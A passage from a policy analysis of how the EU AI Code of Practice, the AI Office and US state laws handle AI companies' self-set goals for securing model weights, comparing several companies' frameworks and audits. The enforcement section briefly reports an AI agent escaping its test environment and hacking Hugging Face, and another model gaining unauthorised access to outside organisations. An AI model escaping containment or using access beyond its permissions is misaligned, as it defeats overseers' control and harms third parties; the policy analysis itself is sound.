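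These rules would prevent a company from changing its goal secretly or without giving a reason. The yearly assessment could also have tested Greenblatt's suspicion, because a company that had broken its old standard before lowering it would have to report the breach. But a company that lowers a goal just before it takes effect would have no breach to report.

Anthropic's footnote would have passed the procedural test because it gave a date, a version number and reasons. If the Code had applied in May 2025, the notice would have been due by 21 May, one day before the release of Opus 4. The company doesn't need the Office's approval for an update or have to wait for a reply.

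However, a Security Goal that left out senior researchers would breach Measure 6.1, because the Code's glossary names them in its definition of insider threats. The rules on updates would only bring the change to the Office's attention. Where the glossary sets no minimum, as with states or an insider's skill, the Office would have to rely on broader duties, such as the requirement to keep the Framework at least state of the art.

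A change in practice can also go undetected under the rules when the text stays the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. For eleven months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, its filters against biological weapons didn't run on traffic from platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated its models. The lapse concerned misuse rather than theft, but a company could overlook a gap in the security of its model weights just as easily. The yearly assessment should reveal such a gap if the company knows about it.

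It is also uncertain which document the rules cover. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for regulatory requirements and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the compliance framework is what counts as its Framework under the Code, Anthropic could rewrite the better-known policy without notifying the AI Office. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes the activist Nathan Calvin, who calls the compliance framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally.

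A future version of the Code could let signatories raise a Security Goal at once but require them to announce a reduction, say, 60 days before relying on it, along with their latest assessment against the old goal. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have relied on its new insider exclusion until 13 July 2025. Before then, it would have had to meet the old standard, delay Opus 4 or persuade the regulator that the change was urgent. However, companies would sometimes have to maintain a mistaken requirement for two months, and might set lower goals from the start to avoid that risk.

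## Comparing and checking the goals of other signatories

Critics could dispute Anthropic's exclusion of insiders from its security goal because Anthropic had published both the old goal and the new one. Most other signatories publish less that critics could dispute. Of OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral, only Microsoft and xAI name external attackers they intend to stop, and neither publishes evidence that it would stop them.

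### What five signatories publish

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), is the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is a February revision that takes the Code into account, and xAI (2026) published its current text on 30 June. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is older than the Code. Three days before the drafters published the Code's final text, Krishna (2025) had already used Amazon's framework in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* to judge the model safe for release. Amazon also refers readers to the framework in a report to the OECD.

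The standards in the table include SOC 2, a type of audit in which accountants check a company's security controls, and NIST 800-171, an American standard for protecting sensitive government information that contractors hold.

| Company | Attackers it intends to stop | Standards cited | When stronger security applies | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Insiders; no outside attacker | ISO 27001 and related standards, SOC 2 | Before release at "High" capability; during development at "Critical" | Certification audits and other external assessments |
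| Microsoft | "Most cybercrime groups and insider threats", for high-risk models | RAND's levels as a benchmark, NIST 800-53, SOC 2 | When a model scores high or critical on a dangerous capability | Simulated attacks, by third parties "where appropriate" |
| Amazon | None stated as a goal | Technical standards for encryption and key storage | When a model reaches a Critical Capability Threshold, before public release | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws; outside reviews of some cloud technology |
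| xAI | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors, others it can foresee | NIST 800-171, SOC 2 | No trigger; one goal, reviewed yearly | SOC 2 evaluations |
| Mistral | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public |

Microsoft comes closest to a goal that outsiders could test, but the word "most" weakens it. Most criminal groups are probably weaker than the ten-person team in the Code's glossary, so a company could stop most of them and still lose its weights to such a team. Microsoft also names attackers only for high-risk models. Lower-scoring models get "robust baseline security protection", although the Code's minimum covers them too unless they are exempt. For critical-risk models, Microsoft promises its strongest safeguards and admits these need more work before they can be effective.

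xAI has the most ambitious list, and it has come a long way. Its framework of August 2025 contained almost nothing on the subject, and AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* dismissed its claim to good security as unjustified and "not credible". xAI (2025) revised the framework in December to comply with a California law, and the June 2026 version adopts the Code's own term, promising to maintain "a documented Security Goal". But xAI doesn't publish that document or specify how strong its attackers are. "State-sponsored" could mean a small contractor or the best-funded agency in the world. The few controls xAI lists, such as encryption and restricted access, are ordinary ones, and they make a promise to withstand states hard to believe without further evidence.

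OpenAI, by contrast, describes its controls in some detail but doesn't identify any outsider they should stop. The controls include approval by several people for access to unreleased weights, which RAND lists at SL3 but the Code's appendix leaves out. The AI Office should know more, because the Model Report has to include the Security Goal.

Amazon gives even more detail about its defences, but does not specify which attackers they would defeat. It names its encryption methods, explains how its custom hardware keeps its own operators out of customers' machines, and describes its monitoring of data centres.

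Mistral signed the whole Code, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the companies that agreed in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged it to publish one. Mistral may have less to protect than the others, since it releases the weights of many of its models and the Code's duty to protect weights ends when they are published. It may also rely on the exemption for models less capable than the best open one. Outsiders can't tell, because the Code doesn't require Mistral to say which of its models are exempt.

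### Triggers that depend on release

Several of these companies tie stronger security to the release of a model. This addresses misuse by customers better than theft, because a thief can take a finished model before its release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, requires adequate safeguards for a model with High capability before deployment, and requires them during development only for a model with Critical capability. Amazon promises not to release a model above its thresholds without safeguards. Both companies protect all their models to some degree, and the Code covers the whole life cycle, so this is mainly a weakness in their public promises.

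OpenAI handled its Astra model better than its written rule required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company tightened its controls before determining whether Astra did, and SecurityBrief Asia reported that the changes included stronger protection and encryption for model weights. According to SC Media, OpenAI had earlier decided to treat all its future models as though they could reach High capability in cyberattacks. That makes the High threshold almost redundant for new models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was also preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

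### Scoring twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison of such documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), which scored the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

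Each company received a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. A score of 0 meant that the framework contained nothing on the subject, 50 that it covered the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 that it met the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others then checked the results for consistency.

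The scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI had 33 and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

On security, Stelling and colleagues scored how clearly each company defined the protection it was aiming for and, separately, how well it described its measures. Meta scored 75 per cent for its goals and 10 per cent for its measures, while OpenAI scored 10 and 40 per cent. Amazon led on measures with 74 per cent, followed by Microsoft with 49, and xAI and Naver scored zero. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had the best-defined goals, at 90 per cent, though the researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

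Proof was much rarer than either, and no company demonstrated that its security measures were sufficient for its own thresholds. Amazon scored highest on proof, at 50 per cent, because it uses mathematical proofs to verify that some components work as designed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 25 per cent for testing their measures, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial process for outsiders to confirm that the measures were good enough, and they scored 25 per cent each.

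These figures measure what companies' documents say, so a company scores badly if it defends its weights well but writes little about it, and scores well if it promises a lot but does little. The researchers also checked whether a company had set a threshold, but not whether the threshold was sensible. A low score doesn't show a breach of the Code, because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard and didn't match their criteria to the Code's provisions, though some are similar.

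Several of the scores are also out of date. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4. Google has raised its recommended levels, Microsoft has revised its framework, OpenAI has added its summary for regulators, and xAI has twice replaced the text that scored zero. Amazon's framework seems unchanged.

In the newer index by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, seven reviewers graded companies' safety frameworks from B− for Anthropic down to F for Mistral and DeepSeek. They found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, too early to include the latest version of xAI's framework, and it doesn't grade Amazon or Microsoft.

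### What it takes to verify a goal

To check whether one of these companies meets its security goal, an outside reviewer first needs a description of the attacker specific enough that the reviewer and the company have the same one in mind. The Code's glossary largely provides this for outside criminals, but for insiders the company would have to supply nearly all the details. It might, for instance, specify a system administrator with one accomplice, six months to prepare and knowledge of the alarms.

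Next, the company has to argue that its controls would stop that attacker, which takes more than listing them. In the administrator's case, the weights may be encrypted on disk, but the machines have to decrypt them to run the model, and the administrator may be able to read the machines' memory. The company might reply that nobody can log in to those machines without a second person's approval. The reviewer should then ask who can change the software that enforces the approval. If the same administrator can, they could remove the requirement, and a list of controls would not show this.

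The company then needs test results, and tests refute a claim much more easily than they confirm it. If hired testers with the attacker's resources steal the weights, the company has missed its goal, but the reviewer learns little from one failed attempt, since a defence that such attackers beat half the time has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a single test. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of attempts succeed, the company would need to see 59 independent attempts all fail (0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05). The Code's glossary gives a budget of up to €1 million per attempt, so the tests could cost up to €59 million.

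No company is likely to pay for that, so testers take shortcuts. They may start inside the network, as if they had already taken over an employee's account, and attack each layer of defence separately. This yields more information for the money, but someone has to judge how the layers work together. Two layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks let through 1 per cent if they fail independently, but 10 per cent if the same flaw defeats both.

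Finally, a reviewer outside the company has to see all this, understand it and be free to report a conclusion. The reviewer needs the failed tests as well as the successful ones, and a record of what the company told the testers not to test. If a company runs ten tests and shows the reviewer only the best three, those results are true but nearly worthless as evidence.

None of the five companies publicly explains all of these steps. Microsoft roughly describes the attacker it has in mind and promises tests. xAI lists attackers but doesn't say how strong they are. Amazon offers proofs for parts of its system, but a proof that encryption software works correctly doesn't rule out misuse by an engineer who has permission to decrypt.

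### What companies can reasonably keep secret

Some of this material would help a thief, so a company should not publish where it stores each copy of the weights, which employees can reach them, what behaviour sets off an alarm or which flaws its engineers have yet to fix. Full test reports contain all of this information, so it makes sense for only a few people to read them. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires only a high-level description of measures in the Framework, and the details go into the confidential Model Report.

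A fair test of the rest is whether a thief would plan differently after reading it. It would make little difference to a thief that a company aims to stop ten professionals with €1 million, that outsiders last tested this in March, or that the testers had three months and didn't reach the weights. The same is true of the number of serious flaws still open after 90 days, as long as the company doesn't describe them. But these facts would let customers, investors and other developers compare companies.

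Publishing a modest security goal carries some risk, because a state agency might concentrate on whichever developer admits that it can't stop one. But a capable agency can probably find this out by probing, and Google and Anthropic already publish which attackers they aim to stop. Amazon publishes the names of its defensive systems, which are more useful to an attacker than a goal would be, so a general need for secrecy can't explain why it states no goal. Its disclosures also make it harder for other companies to object on these grounds.

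A company may also keep its security goal private for a less respectable reason, to avoid an awkward comparison when the goal is lower than its competitors'. Outsiders can't tell this motive from caution. A rule requiring every signatory to publish the same few facts would remove that doubt, and no company would look weaker merely for being more candid.

### Certificates, break-in tests and reviews

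The companies most often cite certificates. For ISO 27001, an outside auditor checks how a company manages its security risks. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, accountants examine whether the controls a company describes worked over a period of months. Both are useful because many thefts exploit neglected basics, such as old accounts that nobody closed. But neither tests security against a specified type of attacker, so OpenAI and xAI could hold the same certificate and differ widely in how well they could stop a criminal gang. The company also largely decides which systems and risks the audit covers, so a reader would need to know whether the auditors looked at the machines that hold the model weights.

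Penetration tests give more direct evidence of whether a company meets its goal. Microsoft describes the most relevant kind, which reasonably simulates "relevant threat actors seeking to steal the model weights". How much such a test shows depends on its terms. Two weeks of testing from outside the network shows little about whether the company could stop a gang with several months, and nothing about whether it could stop an employee. The company usually sets these terms and decides who reads the result.

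An independent security review under Appendix 4.5 of the Code, the part on assurance, could check whether a company's protections meet its own goal. But a company with adequate expertise of its own needn't commission one. METR's model framework also became looser on this point. In the version for the third draft, *Safety and Security Framework*, METR made independent verification compulsory for high-stakes decisions. In the August 2025 version for the final Code, METR wrote only that outside assessments may inform decisions.

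Since late 2026 two signatories have also let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

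This comes closest to giving an outsider the right to inspect. But these organisations specialise in the capabilities and behaviour of AI models, not in network security. OpenAI's assessors work within a scope agreed with the company, so whether they may examine the protection of the weights depends on each agreement. An evaluator with a staff account might well notice that hundreds of people can access the weights, but testing whether one of them could steal the weights requires a different team with permission to attempt it.

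Outside evaluators also add a risk, because each one is another person or organisation with access, so a thorough review of a company's security should cover them too. OpenAI said it would give its testing partners recommended security controls for high-risk work on Astra.

### Known break-ins

Actual breaches test a company's security, and several signatories have had them. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public, so an outsider counting breaches would have missed this one for more than a year.

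Microsoft's best-known case is more serious. In 2023, state-backed Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable, and Microsoft couldn't establish how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft's cloud services held the usual certificates at the time, which suggests that certificates are weak assurance against intrusion. The case doesn't show that a criminal gang could have stolen model weights, because the attackers had a state's support and took email.

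Insiders have caused losses too. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. A customer's employee leaked the Mistral model that RAND counted in early 2024, so a company also has to trust people outside its own staff.

In the most recent case, OpenAI cited an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, as one of two reasons for strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment in August 2026. These changes suggest that OpenAI was more worried about what its own models might do than about theft.

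These cases are a poor basis for ranking companies. They mostly predate the Code, and a company that detects and admits intrusions looks worse than one that does neither. RAND's experts believed that most major state attacks never become public, so a clean record is weak evidence of good security. A breach is most useful for checking a specific claim. If a company says it can stop a lone hacker and a lone hacker gets in, the claim was wrong, and an investigation can show which part of the company's argument failed.

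### Would a fixed level be easier to check?

A fixed level helps most at the start of the process. If every company had to meet SL3, none could choose to defend against only a weaker attacker, and readers could compare Microsoft's claim with xAI's without first working out what "most cybercrime groups" means. Reviewers could also use the same test at every company, which would make testing cheaper and the results comparable.

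A fixed level such as SL3 would not provide the argument and test results needed to show that a company meets it, or a reviewer with access to them. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 50 per cent for measurable security thresholds, because it referred to RAND's levels, but only 25 per cent for evidence that its measures met them. Amazon scored higher than Google DeepMind on evidence, although it named no level. If the drafters had kept SL3, a company could have written "we meet SL3" in its Model Report, but the AI Office would still have had to check whether this was true.

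Removing SL3 also reduced comparability most for insider threats. Several companies name insiders but none describes them, and the AI Office has no common description to use instead. Even RAND's version of the insider threat would have needed more detail before anyone could test against it. For outside criminals, the AI Office could still ask every signatory how it fared against testers with the resources described in the glossary.

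## How Brussels and three US states can enforce a company's own goal

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to make companies answer questions about their security and penalize them for bad answers. Only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), so no national regulator can intervene if it accepts a weak Security Goal. California, New York and Illinois rely more on disclosure. A large developer publishes its own safety rules, and the state can then enforce them against it.

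### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission's powers are in four articles of the Act, which cover requests for information (Article 91), evaluations (Article 92), corrective measures (Article 93) and fines (Article 101).

A request can cover the documents a company had to draw up under the Act and anything else the Office needs to assess compliance. The Office could ask how skilled an insider the company planned for, why it left out foreign intelligence services and what happened in its last ten break-in tests. The company has to answer, and it risks a fine if the answer is incomplete or misleading. This is probably the Office's most useful power over a self-defined goal, because it can use specific questions to make a company clarify a vague goal. It can also prove that an answer is false more easily than that security is inadequate.

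If the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what access the Commission can demand, which includes the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the company's employees have. An expert with those rights could check whether a single administrator can copy the weights, which a certificate doesn't show. It is less clear that the Office could stage a full break-in, since the regulation covers access to the model, not attacks on the company's network.

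Such an evaluation carries its own security risk, because the Commission may require the company to switch off logging of the Commission's access, and logs are one of the main defences against insiders. The outside experts must maintain "appropriate" security protocols, but the regulation does not specify a security level for them either.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. This power doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the security duty. To make a company raise its Security Goal, the Commission has to use a different provision, which applies only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market, and in urgent cases it can keep one off the market before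 opening formal proceedings. These powers work mainly as a threat, because the weights stay on the company's servers and are no harder to steal once the model is off the market.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to inadequate security, a misleading answer, a refusal to give access and a failure to carry out a requested measure. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. In the earlier example of Cedar and Elm, weak security left each company €10 million better off, so a fine of €1.2 billion would deter them if the chance of paying it were above 1 in 120. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €15 million, and the chance of paying it would have to exceed two in three to deter the company. Fines must be proportionate, so the Commission would seldom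 impose the maximum, but they are large enough to worry the biggest developers if the Commission can prove its case.

### What a signature is worth

A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The Code gives no such presumption, as the Future of Life Institute's site artificialintelligenceact.eu points out, so a signatory could follow it and still, in principle, breach Article 55. Signing still has considerable practical benefits. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and says it will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. It must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

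A company that hasn't signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* say it should send the AI Office a report on how it intends to comply. They also suggest comparing its measures with those in the Code, which would indirectly apply the Code's minimum to non-signatories such as Meta. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Both signatories and non-signatories have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

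Signing the Code mainly changes who has to explain first. If a signatory's goal fits the Code's wording, the Office has to explain why meeting a code the Commission itself confirmed as adequate wasn't enough, so any loose wording protects the companies that sign.

### A dispute over a low goal

Hazel, an invented signatory, has a model that can give an untrained person substantial help with making a biological weapon. Its Security Goal copies the Code's description of outside criminals. The goal also covers hostile insiders, but only those who act alone and lack administrator rights. It leaves out nation-states because Hazel doesn't expect any to attack. Hazel has hired no outside testers because it considers its own experts good enough. The AI Office thinks the goal is too low on both insiders and nation-states.

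The Office's strongest basis is the word "adequate" in Article 55, which binds Hazel whether or not it has signed the Code. Recital 115, which helps to interpret the word, lists model theft among the dangers that providers should consider and calls for protection appropriate to "the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". The Office would argue that a model this dangerous needs protection from the administrators best placed to steal it. Hazel would reply that the phrase leaves room for judgement, and that the Code doesn't specify how skilled or privileged an insider a company must plan for.

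The Code tests whether systemic risk is "acceptable". This test helps the Office most if Hazel has broken its own criteria. For example, Hazel's Framework might treat help with biological weapons as unacceptable unless theft is very unlikely. But if Hazel wrote the criteria to suit its existing defences, the Office has to dispute the criteria themselves, as it would with Birch.

Article 55 uses the third phrase, "state of the art", only in the duty to test models, not in the duty to secure them. But the Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so the Office could compare Hazel's assumptions with other companies' best practices. OpenAI already requires several people to approve access to unreleased weights, and xAI includes state-sponsored attackers in its goal. In its defense, Hazel could cite Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which leaves out most of the insiders who can reach the weights.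 The comparison would help the Office less if most companies had weak goals.

Hazel has to supply information and explain how its protections meet its goal. But before the Commission can fine Hazel, it has to establish an infringement and find that Hazel acted intentionally or negligently. It also has to send Hazel its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission's best evidence would come from an evaluation. If an expert with an administrator's account copied a dummy file the size of the weights out of Hazel's network without anyone noticing, Hazel would struggle to argue that its security was adequate.

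The dispute would probably end earlier. During talks with the Office, Hazel could offer to cover administrators and require a second approval for access, and the Commission could make that offer legally binding. This would in effect set a fixed minimum for Hazel, but it wouldn't bind other companies, and they might not learn its details.

A fixed SL3 would have shortened the argument about insiders. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, and its list of measures includes sign-off by several people, so the Office could have shown that Hazel fell short without discussing biology. Hazel would then have been outside the Code and would have had to demonstrate another adequate way to comply. But SL3 wouldn't have been law, so a fine would still have required a breach of Article 55. The Office would also have needed evidence if Hazel had adopted the right goal but defended it badly. On attacks by states, SL3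 might have helped Hazel, because a company that met the level could say it had done what the Code required. The Office would have needed the third draft's separate SL4 duty to answer that.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Part of it dealt with protecting models against physical, human and AI-related risks, which is close to the subject of a Security Goal. Another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

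OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. An agent that can escape its test environment might also be able to carry weights out, though neither incident involved stolen weights.

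Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason for doubt is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A strict reading would exclude a finished but unreleased model, which is what a thief would most want. Recital 115 supports coverage, since it extends protection to the whole life cycle where appropriate. Signatories have accepted a life-cycle duty in the Code, so this gap matters most for companies that haven't signed.

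None of the published accounts mentions a Security Goal, or a finding or fine over the protection of weights. The Commission's guidelines deal mainly with which models and companies the Act covers, not with what adequate security is. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the Code consistently. The Taskforce would be a natural place to agree on how capable an insider every signatory should plan for, but it doesn't appear to have published such an agreement. If it does, the Office should treat the result with some caution, because the companies would be helping to set their own minimum.

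Staffing may limit the Office more than its legal powers do. The Associated Press reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, carried by KIRO 7, that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Christoph described the unit for systemic-risk models as small and cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Office's new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, specialises in verifying and controlling AI-enabled systems. His expertise is useful for checking a company's argument, but examining its defences also requires people who know how to break into networks.

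The Office can partly make up for this with information from others. It has launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers, and an engineer may know long before an inspector does that hundreds of colleagues can copy the weights. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. A majority of the Scientific Panel can issue a formal alert, after which the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

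The Office can also now require access to a model for an evaluation and fine a company that refuses. By May 2026, before these powers began, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Each must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must include the developer's approach to securing unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company. The law doesn't name an attacker or require any particular control, so a developer can choose which attackers to defend against and which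 controls to use. The developer may also leave out details if publishing them would weaken its security.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A materially false or misleading statement about compliance is also a violation, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. The developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

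SB 53 is weaker than the European Code on reporting thefts. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Under the European Code, signatories must report any serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version, from June 2025, required developers to describe protections against unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version follows California's model. It drops the reference to sophisticated actors, sets no minimum level of security, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The European drafters similarly dropped SL3, which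 described an attacker much more precisely. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, a stricter deadline than California's, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It doesn't require an independent audit either.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028 and address the biggest weakness of the other two states' laws, which mostly leave outsiders to judge a company's security from what it chooses to publish. But an auditor will have little definite to check if a company promises only "appropriate" security.

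### Punishing broken promises

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own rules gives the company a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Suppose one developer, Maple, makes ten specific promises, such as having two people approve every access to its weights and hiring outsiders to test its security every year. Another, Oak, promises only to take "appropriate measures". If Maple has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each promise each year, and the lapses are independent, it has about a 40 per cent chance of breaking at least one. If every violation drew the maximum penalty of $1 million, Maple's penalties would average $500,000 a year. Oak's average would be close to zero, even if its weights were much easier to steal.

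The penalties are small for companies with revenue above $500 million, but the risk of bad publicity and lawsuits also encourages them to write weaker goals. Maple's lawyers would probably advise it to replace "every access" with "access where appropriate".

The evidence for this effect is mixed. xAI and other companies made their frameworks fuller as legal deadlines approached, which counts against it. Anthropic chose to keep its compliance framework for regulators separate from its voluntary policy. This fits better, because a company that wanted to state ambitious goals without making them enforceable would do much the same, although Anthropic may have had other reasons.

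The best remedy is a duty that doesn't depend on what the company wrote. In Europe, Oak would still owe adequate security under Article 55, and the AI Office could ask exactly what its "appropriate measures" were, so a vague goal would lead to more questions, not fewer. The Code also requires specific controls whatever the goal, so a signatory gains less by setting a weak one. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent minimum, although their rules against misleading statements would apply to a company that described poor security as excellent.

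Auditors could help in Illinois if they reported that a promise was too vague to test. Regulators can also be more lenient about breaches of specific promises. A company that reports a brief lapse in a demanding control and corrects it should pay a much smaller penalty than one that hides a serious weakness. Article 101 allows this because it requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement. SB 53 similarly ties the penalty to the severity of the violation.

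### When to use principles and when to use rules

The AI Act's "adequate" standard is a broad principle, while the second draft's list of controls was a set of specific rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum and argues that regulators should decide how specific each requirement should be. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but enforcing them takes more resources.

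Schuett and colleagues propose four tests of how specific a requirement should be. Regulators can be more specific when they understand the risk well, when they know what behaviour would reduce it, when legal certainty is important and when companies' interests differ from the public's. The theft of model weights meets the first two tests better than most AI risks do. RAND could draw on real attacks, whereas researchers are still working out how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The fourth test also favours specific rules, because a company doesn't bear all the harm that a stolen model could do.

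Schuett and colleagues therefore put security near the middle of the spectrum. They thought it was too complex, and too dependent on how each company builds its systems, for very detailed rules. But they noted that experts had already written fairly prescriptive guidance, citing RAND's report. They recommended broader principles for companies' overall safety policies and for testing models. They also thought regulators and standards bodies could write good security requirements if they drew on the national security community, which knows more than most companies about attacks by states.

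For frontier AI as a whole, they recommended starting with principles, closely overseeing how companies apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. The requirements should then become more specific over time. American nuclear regulation went the other way, starting with detailed rules and moving towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome without preventing major accidents such as Three Mile Island. But nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, began with more expertise than the industry.

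This argument isn't enough to decide whether the drafters should have kept SL3. The final Code is somewhere in the middle of the spectrum, but so was the third draft, which specified the attacker to defend against and left most of the methods open. The case for the final version depends heavily on close oversight and a capable regulator. The Code is weak on oversight because it leaves outside review largely to the company, and the AI Office is still building its capacity to regulate.

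Their assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules also fits security poorly. The drafters needed only a sentence to require protection against criminals and insiders, while judging whether a company has achieved it could take dozens of expensive tests. An understaffed office has good reason to specify in advance which attackers companies must defend against, and to reserve its experts' time for assessing the defences.

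RAND's experts agreed less about the higher security levels, which suggests that requirements should be more specific at the lower ones. Regulators could write many of the measures for SL1 and SL2 as rules. At SL3, they could specify the kind of attacker companies must defend against and leave companies some choice of methods. For attacks by nation-states, a broad duty with close supervision is probably the best regulators can do for now.

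## Two precedents: payment cards and US defence contracts

Nuclear power is one precedent for choosing between principles and rules, but payment cards and American defence contracts are closer to the problem of model theft because both involve companies holding data that thieves want. The card industry lets a company replace a required control with its own method if it can prove that the method works. The US Department of Defense (DoD) set fixed controls for its contractors, and for years it relied mostly on their own statements that they had followed them.

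### Payment cards: two routes to one objective

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers companies that store, process or transmit card data. The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by the large card networks, writes the standard. Since version 4.0, published in 2022, a company has been able to meet most requirements either by doing what the requirement specifies, which is called the defined approach, or by using the customised approach. The Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* describes the latter as meeting the requirement's stated objective by a method of the company's own.

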